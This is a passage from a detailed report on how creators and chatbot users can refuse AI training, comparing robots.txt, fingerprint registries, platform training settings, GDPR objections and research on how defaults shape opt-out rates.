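| Terms of service that prohibit scraping | 2.1 million on the top 50 domains | 60% |
| robots.txt that disallows GPTBot everywhere | 1.1 million on those domains | 48% |

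Scaling the first three rows up to the whole dataset gives an estimate of about 122 million English-captioned images with some kind of copyright notice. This figure doesn't measure how many people refused AI training, because a copyright notice claims ownership and the researchers' search also picked up Creative Commons licences, which allow some reuse. The terms of service are closer to a refusal, but most of those that prohibited scraping did not mention AI.

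Lee and colleagues found 123,096 images with a notice in the caption, the picture or the file, but fewer than 750 had a notice in more than one place. A filter that read only captions would have missed over 90% of the images with notices.

Watermarks were hard for software to find. A careful developer might filter LAION-5B by its watermark score, but a manual check of 1,308 of its images found that the score caught only about half of the watermarked ones at the usual threshold. Two-thirds of the images it flagged had no watermark. Of four other detectors the researchers tested on CommonPool, the one that best balanced finding watermarks against avoiding false alarms found 59% of the watermarks, and about half of its alarms were false.

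Terms of service are also hard to use, because CommonPool, like LAION-5B, records the address of the image and not of the page that displayed it. More than a quarter of the images on the top 50 domains were stored with content delivery networks, and another 19% with website hosts. If a photographer rents storage from Amazon, a developer can't learn her wishes from Amazon's terms, and the dataset doesn't include the address of her own page.

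The robots.txt results show that a refusal may not apply to the person who downloads the images. Nearly half of the images came from servers that disallow GPTBot, but under 2% came from servers whose wildcard rule disallows everything. The standard tool for downloading CommonPool doesn't identify itself as GPTBot, so it could take most of these images even if it obeyed robots.txt.

Lee and colleagues also found about 314,000 images on servers that completely disallow Common Crawl's CCBot. They suspect the owners added the rule after Common Crawl had archived the pages. Another possible explanation is that the researchers read the robots.txt of the server that holds the picture, whereas CCBot would have followed the robots.txt of the page that links to it. If the photographer's picture server refuses CCBot but the travel blog doesn't, the link on the blog can still enter the archive.

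### Recognising the work itself

Besides criticising today's tools, Newton-Rex argues that no opt-out could reliably cover downstream copies, meaning copies the owner doesn't control. A composer's song turns up in other people's videos, and a newspaper article circulates as screenshots on social media. He cites his own catalogue, which is spread over MySpace, SoundCloud, Spotify, sheet-music sites and several other services, and partly licensed by other companies. Smart glasses can also record a work with no web address or metadata involved.

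A do-not-train registry would list works whose owners have refused AI training, and software would look for those works in datasets. Newton-Rex argues that the software would miss altered versions, bootleg concert recordings, lyrics inside a song, and text saved as an image.

A more hopeful study, published for the European Commission in July 2026, found an EU-wide registry technically feasible and proposed a pilot, as Preiss (2026) reports in *EU study backs copyright registry pilot for AI training opt-outs*. The registry would use the International Standard Content Code (ISCC), an open standard for fingerprints. Wolters Kluwer's *TDM registry*, a blog post by a supporter of the idea, describes the procedure. The photographer's software computes a code from her picture and stores it in the registry with her refusal. A collector later computes a code for each file it has obtained and checks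 the registry for a match.

With such a registry, the photographer would not have to find the travel blog. Her refusal would apply to the travel blog's copy because the two pictures produce matching codes, and she could change her mind by editing one record. According to the blog post, the codes still match after a picture is compressed, cropped or slightly edited.

Fingerprinting answers part of Newton-Rex's argument. A fingerprint should catch the ordinary reposts that Spawning's list of addresses misses, and for a photograph those may be most of the copies. It is much less promising for a composer or a writer. A new recording of a song has the same tune but different sound, and a screenshot of an article is an image rather than text. "Impossible" is therefore too strong for photographs, though close to right for melodies and prose.

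Even with a good match, the check can keep the lighthouse picture out of training but can't prevent the download, because the collector needs the file to compute the code. Pinsent Masons' *AI opt-out registry for content creators backed in new study* notes that the registry would not settle who owns a work. Someone else could presumably register the photographer's picture. *EU Commission publishes feasibility study on TDM right reservation registry*, from STM, a trade association of academic publishers, objects that the system would be expensive and would not resolve whether AI companies comply.

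A do-not-train registry is still a proposal. In *From a Registry to a Registry Ecosystem*, Keller and Posth (2026) start from the premise that creators in the EU still have no reliable way to get an opt-out to the companies that must respect it. Both favour registries and spent 18 months on a working one for public-domain works, so they have no obvious reason to exaggerate the problem.

In May 2024, OpenAI promised to build its own recognition tool, Media Manager, which was supposed to identify copyrighted text, images, audio and video across many sources and apply the owners' preferences. The company aimed to have it in place by 2025, but TechCrunch reported at the start of that January that OpenAI had missed the date. The shared robots.txt token, an opt-out that OpenAI backed in October 2026, applies to an owner's website and doesn't cover copies on other people's websites.

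RSL Media, a non-profit co-founded by the actor Cate Blanchett, has started a registry with similar ambitions. Its standard covers a work "wherever it appears", according to Venable's *A New Framework for AI Permissions in Entertainment* (2026). The Nelson Meers Foundation announced that people could register only their identity, such as their name, face and voice, when the registry opened in June 2026. Creative works were to follow. A declaration can cover every copy in principle, but a collector still needs software that recognises the copies.

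### Copies in an archive

News articles also have downstream copies in Common Crawl's archive. In November 2025, Alex Reisner reported in *The Atlantic* that the archive contained large numbers of paywalled articles. Many news sites send the whole article to the reader's browser and then run a script that hides it from non-subscribers. Common Crawl's crawler saves the page without running the script, so it gets the full text.

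Some publishers had asked for their articles to be removed from the archive and had heard that this was under way. But Reisner found that none of the content files appeared to have changed since 2016.

Skrenta, Common Crawl's director, replied that CCBot collects publicly accessible pages, does not log in to sites and does not go behind paywalls. The two accounts of the paywalls can both be true, because a page that sends its full text to every visitor is technically publicly accessible, even if the publisher meant only subscribers to read it. On removals, Skrenta's own statement that the archive files cannot be changed fits Reisner's finding that the articles were still there.

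The American publishers' letter telling Common Crawl to stop scraping came from Digital Content Next, a trade group whose members include the Associated Press, the *New York Times* and Bloomberg. The group also demanded that Common Crawl remove members' articles, including subscriber-only ones. According to Search Engine Land, the group alleged that Common Crawl told some publishers it was complying and only later cited technical costs and delays that prevented full removal. The group also objects to having to ask, writing that "copyright law is not an opt-out regime," as quoted by Search Engine Journal.

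BigCode is an open research project led by Hugging Face and the software company ServiceNow. In 2022 it published The Stack, a dataset of openly licensed code from GitHub, the site where programmers share their projects. Programmers could enter their GitHub username to see which of their projects the dataset contained, and ask BigCode to remove them. BigCode left those projects out of later versions, and its terms required users of the dataset to switch to the newest usable version.

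This collector was rare in telling people what it had taken and trying to recall the old copies. Removal still depended on programmers hearing about the dataset and on its users following the terms. A request covered only the programmer's own projects, so code that someone else had pasted into their own project would presumably have stayed.

### The odds for ten copies

Suppose ten copies of the lighthouse picture are online, and each has a 90% chance of staying out of a training set, regardless of what happens to the others. The chance that all ten stay out is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. For n copies that each stay out with probability p, the chance is pⁿ. At 90% per copy, that is 81% for two copies and about 0.5% for fifty. Keeping all ten out with 90% probability would require about a 99% chance for each copy.

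The 35% estimate is usually too low because, in practice, the copies are not independent. Fifty domains supplied 45% of the CommonPool sample, which suggests that many copies sit on the same few services. If the ten copies are on four platforms, and each platform's copies either all stay out or all get in, the chance that all ten stay out rises to 0.9⁴, or about 66%. If a single decision covers every copy, such as whether the developer checks a fingerprint registry that catches them all, the chance is 90%.

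Assuming that every copy has the same chance of staying out can mislead in the other direction. Suppose nine copies on well-run sites each have a 99% chance, while the tenth, on an abandoned blog, has a 10% chance. The average is still 90%, but the chance that all ten stay out falls to about 9%. The photographer's protection depends mostly on the blog, where she has the least control.

The expected number of copies that get through is easier to trust, because it doesn't depend on whether the copies are caught independently. If the registry catches an average of 90% of copies, one in ten is expected to get through. Since developers often remove duplicates before training, one copy may contribute about as much to the model as ten.

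## What does turning off a platform's training setting change?

OpenAI can recognise the letter that the tenant wrote with ChatGPT's help without a fingerprint, because he typed it into his own account. The company can look up his training setting before it uses the conversation. The best argument for platform settings is that a chat service can apply a person's choice exactly, since it knows whose conversation it holds and what that person chose, and it controls the copy it would train on. A collector that finds the lighthouse picture on a travel blog has to work out who owns it and what she wants.

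A platform can also offer finer choices than a web signal. Temporary chats in ChatGPT and incognito chats in Claude are not used for training, whatever the account's main setting. The tenant could leave training on when he asks about recipes and use a temporary chat to ask about his landlord.

In practice, a refusal covers only what the company's own rules say it covers, and those rules differ.

| Service and year of terms | Training at the start | What a refusal covers | Data the company already holds | How long the company keeps data |
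|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, 2026 | On | New chats; voice and Codex environments have their own controls | No promise about earlier chats | Until the user deletes a chat, then up to 30 days |
| Claude, 2026 | User chooses at sign-up; the terms allow training unless the user opts out | New chats and coding sessions | Stored chats stay out of future training runs | Up to 5 years in training pipelines if the user allows training; deleted chats go within 30 days |
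| Gemini, 2026 | On for adults | Future chats | No promise about earlier chats | 18 months unless the user changes it; up to 3 years for chats that reviewers have read |
| Meta in the EU, 2025 | On | Adults' public posts and comments, and chats with Meta AI | Future training only | As long as Meta needs it |
| LinkedIn, 2025 | On | Profile details and posts; LinkedIn excludes private messages anyway | Future training only | Generally while the account is open |
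| X, 2025 | On | Public posts, and chats with its chatbot Grok | No clear promise | Up to 30 days after deletion, for Grok chats |

Even within one company, one setting may not cover all the data used for training. OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT* describes a main setting called "Improve the model for everyone". For signed-in users, it applies across the web and phone apps, but people who use ChatGPT without signing in have to set it in each browser. Codex has a separate setting for training on extra material from a programmer's coding environment, and neither the main setting nor OpenAI's privacy portal changes it.

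### Old chats and deleted chats

Suppose the tenant had used Claude to write his letter in March, then turned off training in June. The March chat would stay out of any training run that began after June. Anthropic promises this in *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?*, but the promise does not cover runs already under way or models already trained. In *How your data is used to improve model performance*, OpenAI promises only that new conversations will stay out of training once a user opts out.

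A ChatGPT user who is worried about an old conversation can delete it, but archiving it will not remove it. OpenAI schedules deleted chats for permanent deletion within 30 days, according to its *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, unless it needs them for security or legal reasons or has already removed the details that link them to the account. A chat that OpenAI had copied into a training dataset without those details could therefore survive.

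Turning off training doesn't make a company delete anything. In 2025, a US court hearing the *New York Times*'s lawsuit ordered OpenAI to preserve chats it would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI told users that the order did not change their training settings. The tenant's letter could have stayed on OpenAI's servers because of the lawsuit while his setting kept it out of training.

Google's "Keep Activity" setting long controlled both whether a Gemini user had a chat history and whether Google could train on the chats. The anoni.net community checked Google's help pages on 8 November and found the setting on by default for adults, with no distinction between free and paying users (*Scope and opt-out of model training on Gemini personal account chats*, 2026). Anyone who wanted to refuse training had to give up their history or use temporary chats.

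Nine days later, McNeal (2026) reported in *Google now lets Gemini users opt out of AI training* that an update due worldwide within weeks would let people refuse training and keep their history. But when history is off, Google will now hold chats for about two months, up from 72 hours, according to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026). The update therefore helps people who want their history, but it is worse for those who had turned history off so that Google would hold as little as possible.

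### What companies can use after a refusal

Feedback is the exception that users are most likely to trigger. If ChatGPT gets the tenant's notice period wrong and he clicks the thumbs-down button, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation, including anything he typed about his rent and landlord, even though he has opted out. Google's new switch doesn't cover feedback either, according to 杨 (2026), in *谷歌为 Gemini 推出新隐私设置*, a report on the Chinese technology site DoNews.

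Under Google's May 2026 rules, feedback from someone who had turned off Keep Activity could include the last 24 hours of their chats and any files in them. When a user gives feedback to Anthropic, the company stores the whole conversation for up to five years. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, it separates feedback from the user's ID before using it.

Safety review is another exception. Anthropic may train models for its Safeguards team, which detects misuse, on conversations that its automated systems flag. OpenAI may train on sessions in Daybreak, a programme that gives approved users access for sensitive security work, even when those users have turned off their main training setting.

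There is a reasonable case for using flagged conversations even when someone has turned the setting off. Otherwise, someone trying to misuse a chatbot could switch off training and keep those attempts out of the data the company uses to learn to recognise misuse. But people lose out when a classifier flags their harmless conversations by mistake, and they may never find out.

Google has a broader exception. Whatever a user's activity settings, the company can anonymise chats and use the resulting data to improve its services. Human reviewers may also read chats for safety purposes after a user has refused training.

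Business customers mostly get the opposite default. OpenAI does not train on content from ChatGPT Business, Enterprise or Edu unless the customer agrees, and Anthropic's consumer training rules do not apply to its commercial services. Paid individual plans such as ChatGPT Plus and Claude Max still fall under the consumer rules. OpenAI and Anthropic can evidently run a chatbot business on an opt-in rule, since they already do so for business customers.

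### Anthropic's change of terms in 2025

Until 2025 Anthropic had an opt-in rule for consumers too, under which it would train on their chats only if they had explicitly agreed, apart from exceptions such as feedback. On 28 August 2025 the company's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* announced a new arrangement for the Free, Pro and Max plans. It also covered Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, when used through those accounts.

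New users would choose whether to allow training during sign-up. Existing users saw a pop-up. The Decoder's *Anthropic uses a questionable dark pattern to obtain user consent* describes it as having a prominent black "Accept" button and a small training toggle that was already on. A dark pattern is a design that steers people towards a choice they might not otherwise make. A person who clicked the button without touching the toggle accepted the new terms and also allowed training.

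Anthropic gave users until 28 September, later extended to 8 October, to choose whether their chats could be used for training. After that, they had to choose before they could continue using Claude. This was better than a change buried in a privacy policy, because every active user at least saw the setting. The new rule applied only to new or resumed chats, so anyone who never came back contributed nothing, but adding a message to an old conversation brought it under the rule.

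Anthropic described the change as giving users a choice, and its privacy pages state that it trains on chats "if you choose to allow us to". But under its *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), the company may train on a user's material "unless you opt out of training through your account settings". Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, classified the change as a move from opt-in to opt-out. That description is better because the toggle is preset and people tend to leave preset options alone.

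At the same time, Anthropic extended data retention from 30 days to five years for people who allow training, and kept the 30-day period for those who refuse. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, the five-year copies are kept in its training pipelines in a de-identified format, and the 30 days are how long it takes to remove a deleted chat from storage. The company can keep conversations for up to two years if they break its usage policy, and the scores its safety systems assign to them for up to seven years.

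Anthropic gave two main reasons for wanting the data: real conversations would help it detect harmful content more accurately and flag fewer harmless chats, and they would improve future models' coding, analysis and reasoning. It said the longer retention would support both kinds of work. These are plausible reasons to want more data, but they don't explain why the toggle was on by default, because they would apply equally to data from people who had switched it on themselves. A company that wanted as many conversations as possible would have an obvious motive for that default.

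The rule appears to have stayed the same since. Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* summarizes later revisions that took effect in January and July 2026, on topics such as health data, connected apps and age checks. Neither summary mentions a change to the training choice, and the July summary repeats that users can control whether Anthropic uses their conversations to improve its models.

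### What the Stanford researchers found

Anthropic's change brought it into line with its competitors. King, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, examined the policies of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, which by some estimates accounted for nearly 90% of the US chatbot market. The Stanford team collected 28 documents. They started from each company's main privacy policy as of May 2025 and followed its links to anything that covered the chatbot. They also opened new accounts to find the documents shown during sign-up and in the settings.

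The researchers labelled passages by hand, using categories based mainly on California's privacy law and adding others for matters such as training data. A second team member reviewed each person's labels. They avoided using language models for the analysis because they worried about errors.

King and colleagues concluded that all six companies appeared to train on consumer chats by default, after accounting for Anthropic's switch. The evidence is weakest for Amazon, whose written policies did not address the question. The researchers relied on a notice in its Nova chatbot that Amazon may use interactions to improve its services, "including AI models", and their summary table marks Amazon's default as "Not Specified". They are also inconsistent about Google, reporting no clear opt-out in the text but listing one in the table. The table seems more accurate, since Google's 2026 notice describes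 a setting that stops training.

The evidence is firmer that companies spread information about their data practices across several documents. Users had to consult at least six to learn how OpenAI used their chats, and nearly every company described some practices only in secondary pages. King and colleagues found it difficult to piece the information together and thought it might be practically impossible for consumers. If the main privacy policy doesn't mention a practice, a user can't conclude that the company doesn't do it.

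Of the companies studied, only Microsoft described removing details such as names, phone numbers and addresses from users' conversations before training. Four companies appeared to train on teenagers' chats, but for some of them the researchers inferred this because the companies accepted teenage users and described no separate treatment. Google said it would use teenagers' chats only if they opted in.

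All of this is based on what companies wrote, and the researchers had no access to the training systems. A company that writes "may" might do less than its wording allows. The researchers recommended that policymakers require opt-in consent for training on chats.

### Meta's objection form in the EU

King and colleagues found no clear opt-out in Meta's policies. In the EU, however, Meta offers users an opt-out form because of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law.

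Under the GDPR, a company needs a legal basis to process personal data, such as consent or "legitimate interests". The latter allows processing without consent if the company needs the data for a legitimate purpose and the interests and rights of the people concerned do not outweigh that purpose. Meta relies on this basis to train on public posts, and Google cites it for using Gemini chats to improve its models.

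When a company relies on legitimate interests, Article 21 of the GDPR lets a person object at any time, on grounds relating to their "particular situation". The company must then stop using the data unless it can show compelling grounds that override the person's interests, or needs the data for legal claims. The right is absolute only for direct marketing, where people don't have to give a reason.

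AI training isn't direct marketing, so Meta could have asked objectors for their reasons and disputed them. Its 2024 objection form asked people to explain how the processing affected them. Meta paused its plans that June at the request of Ireland's data protection authority, its lead regulator in the EU. When Meta resumed them in April 2025, it promised to honour every objection and no longer required users to give a reason. The wording of Article 21 doesn't require this much, so users depend on Meta's promise for the rest.

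#### The Cologne decision

The consumer association of North Rhine-Westphalia, a German state, asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne for an injunction to stop the training before it began on 27 May 2025. The court refused on 23 May. It made only a preliminary assessment of the law because these were fast-track proceedings.

The court accepted that training AI was a legitimate purpose and that Meta had no equally effective, less intrusive way to achieve it. Meta needed large amounts of data, which it could not reliably anonymise in full. The opt-out mattered when the court weighed users' interests against Meta's, because users could prevent the processing by objecting or by making their posts non-public. Meta had also announced its plans in 2024 and notified people through its apps.

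The opt-out was one of several points in Meta's favour. The court also noted that Meta would use only public material that search engines could find and would leave out identifiers such as users' names and email addresses. The opt-out form helped Meta justify training on the posts of people who never used it, including anyone who had missed the notification, though the court didn't hold that offering a form is enough to make training lawful.

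#### Other people's posts

Suppose the tenant objects through his Facebook account. His sister then posts a public photo of him outside his old flat, with a caption that gives his first name and mentions the eviction. She hasn't objected, so Meta can train on her post. Meta has told users that it may still process information about people who object if they appear in someone else's photo or someone else mentions them in a post.

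A setting works because the company can match content to an account, and the tenant's sister posted this picture from hers. He can ask her to object, delete the picture or limit it to friends. The two protections the Cologne court emphasised are not much use to people without a Facebook or Instagram account, since they have no posts of their own to make private.

The court knew that the training data would contain information about third parties, including children, and that some of it would be sensitive. The GDPR generally prohibits processing sensitive data, such as details of someone's health, unless an exception applies. If a user had posted such details about somebody else, the court thought the prohibition would apply once that person asked for the details to be removed. That person would have to discover the post before they could ask.

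### What outsiders can check

Open Terms Archive, the project behind Wheeler's record of Anthropic's change, saves successive versions of online terms so that anyone can compare a company's wording over time. Wheeler's entry appeared the day after the announcement and lists 25 September as the policy's effective date. Anthropic's own log lists 28 September, a discrepancy that shows why keeping the original text is useful.

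Researchers can also open a new account to check a toggle's default setting, or photograph a pop-up before the company changes it. But they can't see whether the toggle keeps a conversation out of a training set. The tenant's message has to reach OpenAI's servers for ChatGPT to answer it, so the traffic from his computer would look the same with training on or off. He has no record comparable to the photographer's server log, where she can at least look for GPTBot.

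A user could plant an invented sentence in a chat with training off and ask a later model to complete it. If the model reproduced the sentence, the user would have good evidence that the platform had trained on the chat despite the setting. If it didn't, the user would learn very little, because models usually don't repeat something they saw once in training.

A regulator or court can demand internal records. The US Federal Trade Commission has made three companies delete personal data they had used to train AI systems, along with the algorithms built from it. The commission had not taken action against a large language model developer over privacy when King and colleagues published their study in September 2025.

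## How many people opt out, and what do defaults do?

How many people opt out depends partly on the default effect, people's tendency to keep whatever option applies if they do nothing.

### Experiments on defaults

The best-known evidence concerns organ donation. In 2003 the behavioural scientists Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein asked 161 people online whether they would be donors. One group had to imagine moving to a state where people were donors only if they signed up. Another imagined a state where everyone was a donor unless they objected, and a third had to choose with no default. In the opt-in group 42% agreed to donate, compared with 82% in the opt-out group and 79% in the group with no default.

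Changing the default took one click, so physical effort explains little of the gap. Johnson and Goldstein suggested that people may read a default as a recommendation, or may see it as something they already have and don't want to give up. In the third group, where people had to choose, 79% agreed to be donors, so many of the people who stayed non-donors in the opt-in group were probably not expressing an objection.

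Johnson and Goldstein also compared European countries. In four opt-in countries, between 4% and 28% of people had agreed to be donors. In the opt-out countries, at least 86% counted as donors because they had not objected. The Netherlands, an opt-in country of 15.8 million people, had sent more than 12 million letters asking people to register, but its donor rate did not change.

Actual donations differed much less. After controlling for things like education, religion and transplant infrastructure, Johnson and Goldstein estimated that an opt-out rule raised donations by about 16%, from 14.1 to 16.4 per million people. Families can still object, and hospitals need the capacity to perform transplants. A later review, *Does changing defaults save lives* (2019), also treats presumed consent as one factor among many. Similarly, a default can record an opt-out from AI training for thousands of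 websites without keeping any of them out of a training set.

*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) pooled 58 datasets, covering 73,675 people, that each compared an opt-in version of a choice with an opt-out version. For yes-or-no choices, preselecting an option raised its uptake by about 27 percentage points on average. Across all the datasets, the average effect was 0.68 standard deviations, which researchers conventionally call medium-sized.

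The results varied widely. Of the 58 comparisons, 46 found a significant effect in the expected direction, ten found no significant effect and two found the reverse. Defaults influenced consumer choices more than environmental ones, and had a stronger effect when people took them as a recommendation or as the status quo. A chatbot's training switch seems to meet these conditions, but the search for studies ended in 2017, before anyone could have tested such a switch.

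A closer precedent is AdChoices, which the American advertising industry introduced in 2010 to let people opt out of online ads based on their browsing. Clicking an icon on an ad took them to a website where they could opt out. Johnson, Shriver and Du (2020) studied an ad exchange's transaction records in *Consumer Privacy Choice in Online Advertising*. They found that only 0.23% of American ad impressions came from users who had opted out, although people express strong privacy concerns in surveys.

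That is a share of ads rather than people, and it leaves out anyone who blocks ads. People who opted out tended to be more technically sophisticated, and opt-out rates were higher in older and wealthier cities. Ads shown to them also brought in 52% less revenue than comparable ads, so the industry had little reason to make the opt-out easier to find.

### Two challenges to the default effect

Defaults are one kind of nudge, which changes how a choice is presented without changing the options. Journals are more likely to publish nudge experiments that worked, which inflates the average published effect. *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed a large collection of these experiments with a method that corrects for this bias. The correction reduced the estimated average effect from 0.43 standard deviations to 0.04.

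The estimate for nudges that change the structure of a choice, which include defaults, fell from 0.58 to 0.12, with a plausible range from zero to 0.43. Maier and colleagues called the evidence for this category undecided. They found evidence against an average effect for the other two categories, nudges that provide information and nudges that provide assistance.

Jachimowicz and colleagues had checked their own data for publication bias and reached nearly the opposite result. Their method suggested that studies with large effects were missing, and that adding them would raise the average effect from 0.68 to 0.80. They advised caution because one of their tests is unreliable when results vary as much as theirs did.

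Critics objected that Maier and colleagues had averaged very different experiments, as had the researchers whose collection they reanalysed. In Bayesian Spectacles' *Rejoinder*, Maier's team agreed that this variation is an important issue. Some nudges could have a large effect even if the average across all nudges is near zero, so the correction does not show that defaults are ineffective. But it does make the 27-point figure a poor guide to AI training, where direct measurements are more useful.

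The effects of defaults may also fade over time. *Smaller than We Thought?* (Choi, Laibson and colleagues, 2024) studied nine American companies that had introduced automatic retirement saving, automatic increases in saving, or both. It compared 62,430 employees hired in the year after the change with 55,937 hired in the year before. Extrapolating from the first year, as early research had done, suggested that the policies raised saving by 2.6% of income, but the long-run increase was 0.6%.

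Employees without automatic saving caught up over time, many people left their jobs, and those who left withdrew 42% of their balances. Across 21 pension plans, only 43% of employees accepted the first automatic increase and 29% accepted the third, whereas earlier research had put acceptance at about 85%.

A photographer who learns about AI opt-outs late cannot catch up in the same way, because opting out does not change models already trained on her pictures. The pension results also suggest that people override defaults when they notice losing something. An employee can see a higher contribution on a payslip, while someone whose chats are used for training sees no difference, so people may well stick with the training default for longer.

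### How many websites refuse

Because robots.txt files are public, researchers can count how many websites opt out. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre et al., 2024) audited the websites behind three AI training datasets. According to Lawenda, it found restrictive rules on 26.5% of the 2,000 domains that supplied the most text, compared with 3.4% of a random sample. A small share of sites can therefore withhold a much larger share of the text.

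Liu and colleagues followed the robots.txt files of 40,455 consistently popular sites from October 2022 to October 2024. Refusals jumped after OpenAI announced the names of its crawlers in August 2023, then grew slowly. By October 2024, about 12% to 14% of the most popular sites fully disallowed at least one AI crawler, compared with 8% to 10% of the rest. Between August 2023 and October 2024, 484 sites removed their restrictions on OpenAI's GPTBot, many of them owned by publishers that had signed licensing deals with the company.

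The rate for popular sites in 2026 looks similar. Andrews's *Four in 10 sites block AI bots with robots.txt* reports figures from Zyte, a web-scraping company, on 11,100 popular landing pages. A disallow rule named an AI crawler for 12.7% of them. The share among newspapers was 64%.

The 12.7% is a safer figure than the "four in 10" in the title, which includes another 27.2% of sites that supposedly block every bot with a wildcard rule. The 27.2% looks too high, because Liu and colleagues found such a rule on fewer than 2% of the popular sites they studied, and when Lawenda counted blocks of all crawlers in five countries, the national rates rose only slightly.

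Less prominent sites refuse much less often. *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (Mehri, Ebadi and colleagues, 2026) covers the robots.txt files of 569 start-ups backed by the investment firm Y Combinator, as read on 7 October 2026. Only 3.2% blocked an AI training crawler, and 82.1% named no AI crawler. The researchers run a company that measures how visible businesses are in AI answers, but they fixed their main rules before the full collection and released their data.

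### Who set the refusals

None of these counts distinguishes refusals that site owners wrote from those that hosting firms or shop platforms added. Lawenda made this distinction for Poland, the Czech Republic, Slovakia, Hungary and Germany. In October 2026, Lawenda crawled every domain that Common Crawl had recorded in those countries' national zones, such as .cz and .de, and reached 3,445,751 sites.

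A site counted as opting out if its robots.txt named an AI crawler and blocked it from the whole site, or contained a Content Signals line against training. Lawenda also counted some rarer forms of opt-out, but not wildcard rules, since those don't mention AI. By this definition, 45,837 sites (1.3%) opted out. National rates ranged from 0.70% in Germany to 3.82% in the Czech Republic.

Lawenda then compared each robots.txt file with the templates vendors supply to customers, and looked for identical files on different sites. Some vendors include a refusal by default, which is a delegated opt-out, while others offer one that the customer has to switch on.

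| Vendor | What the owner has to do | Share of the vendor's sites with the opt-out |
|---|---|---|
| IdoSell, a Polish shop platform | Nothing; the refusal is on by default | 95.2% |
| Shoptet, a shop platform | Nothing; the refusal is on by default | 60.3% of Czech shops, 62.4% of Slovak, 67.0% of Hungarian |
| Cloudflare's managed robots.txt | Switch it on | 0.32% to 2.09%, depending on the country |
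| Squarespace, a website builder | Switch it on | 0.19% |

Shoptet's template produced 78% of the opt-outs on the Czech list. Without those opt-outs, the Czech rate would drop from 3.82% to 0.84%. About 60% of Shoptet's Czech shops carry the opt-out, so roughly one in twenty sites on the list must be a Shoptet shop. When Lawenda controlled for platform in a statistical model, the gap between the Czech Republic and Germany shrank from 3.24 percentage points to 0.33.

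Few site owners write their own opt-outs. After ignoring trivial differences between files, Lawenda found that only 0.23% to 0.44% of sites, depending on the country, had a unique file with an opt-out. Software probably wrote some of those files too, because 43% of the files first classed as individual looked machine-generated.

#### What the Common Crawl lists leave out

Lawenda's lists miss many of the sites that opt out, as will any count based on Common Crawl's records. Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, obeys robots.txt, so a site that blocks it rarely appears in those records.

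The Slovak registry publishes all 493,505 registered .sk domains, so Lawenda could compare a random sample of them with the Common Crawl list. Lawenda drew 10,000 domains and reached 7,787. Of these, 4.30% opted out, compared with 2.94% on the Common Crawl list, which means the list missed about a third of the opt-outs.

Sites that block CCBot explain the difference. They made up 2.75% of the sampled sites missing from the list but only 0.35% of those on it. Opt-outs that did not name CCBot were about equally common in both groups. The national rates for all five countries are therefore probably too low, although only the Slovak registry publishes the list needed to check this.

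The random sample also changes the estimate of who makes the decision to opt out. Vendor defaults produced 71% of the opt-outs on the Slovak list but only 30% of those in the sample, where individual files produced 47%. Cloudflare's managed file blocks CCBot, and 46 of the 47 sampled sites that used it were missing from the list. Delegated opt-outs are still a large part of the total, but the three-quarters share on the Czech list is probably an overestimate too.

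#### Association and cause

Lawenda's comparison of vendors shows only an association, since nobody assigned websites to platforms at random. Merchants who choose IdoSell may feel differently about AI than people who build a website with Squarespace. Lawenda also identified each platform from the same robots.txt file that carries the opt-out, and counted merchants who had replaced the platform's file as having no platform. This probably makes merchants look less likely to change the defaults than they are.

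The timing at Shoptet is better evidence that the refusals came from a default. Lawenda looked at archived robots.txt files from 25 shops, and in 23 of them the refusal first appeared between mid-August and mid-September 2026. The 23 shopkeepers are unlikely to have each decided to refuse AI training within a few weeks and chosen the same wording. A trial shop that opened in November had the refusal preselected.

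This is strong evidence that Shoptet put the line there. We don't know how many owners have noticed it, or how many would have refused without it. About 1% of the shops have a line that permits every use, and the rest have no Content Signals line, perhaps because their setting has no value.

### Who opts out

Popular sites opt out far more often than ordinary ones. Lawenda compared sites on Tranco, a ranking of the web's most popular domains, with unranked sites in the same country. The ranked sites were between 3.6 and 13 times as likely to opt out, and the gap persisted after accounting for platform and country. Of the 131 German sites in the world's top 10,000, 31.3% opted out.

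Opt-out rates also vary by the subject of the site. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, found that more than 14% of news and entertainment sites disallowed GPTBot, compared with 4% of shopping sites. Newspapers may have more reason than shops to block crawlers because text is what they sell.

Individual artists also depend on selling their work, but have fewer resources than a newspaper. Liu and colleagues surveyed 203 artists, most of them professionals, and found that 59% had never heard of robots.txt. Among those who then read a short explanation and understood it, 75% said they were likely to use robots.txt. Over 97% of all the artists said they would want to use a tool that blocked AI crawlers from their sites.

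The researchers recruited participants through artists' networks, and the sample was probably more worried about AI than artists in general. Of the 83% who had taken some action, 71% used Glaze, a tool for protecting artwork from AI that one of the researchers helped develop. The survey is therefore better evidence about why concerned artists don't act than about how many artists are concerned.

Of the 38 artists who had their own website and already knew about robots.txt, 27 had not used it. Their most common reason was not knowing how. Nine of the 38 said they had no control over the file.

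Liu and colleagues then checked 1,182 artists' websites. Most used hosting services that don't let customers edit robots.txt. Squarespace offers a single button to refuse AI crawlers, but only 17% of the artists there (49 of 293) had used it. None of the artists on the paid version of Wix, who could edit robots.txt, had done so. The researchers found Wix's interface confusing when they tried to edit the file themselves.

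### Refusals on platforms

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, LinkedIn and X do not appear to have published a comparable count of people who refuse training in their account settings. They could presumably produce one, since they need to know each user's setting before they train on that person's data.

The closest evidence comes from noyb's *only 7% of users want Meta to use their personal data* (2025), which reports a survey of 1,000 German Meta users. The privacy campaign group noyb, which opposes Meta's use of the data, commissioned the survey from the Gallup Institute. Almost 75% of the users had heard of Meta's plans to train AI on personal data, but only 7% wanted their data used. We can't infer how many users sent Meta an objection, or assume that the other 93% minded, since some may not have cared.

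### Indifference or inability

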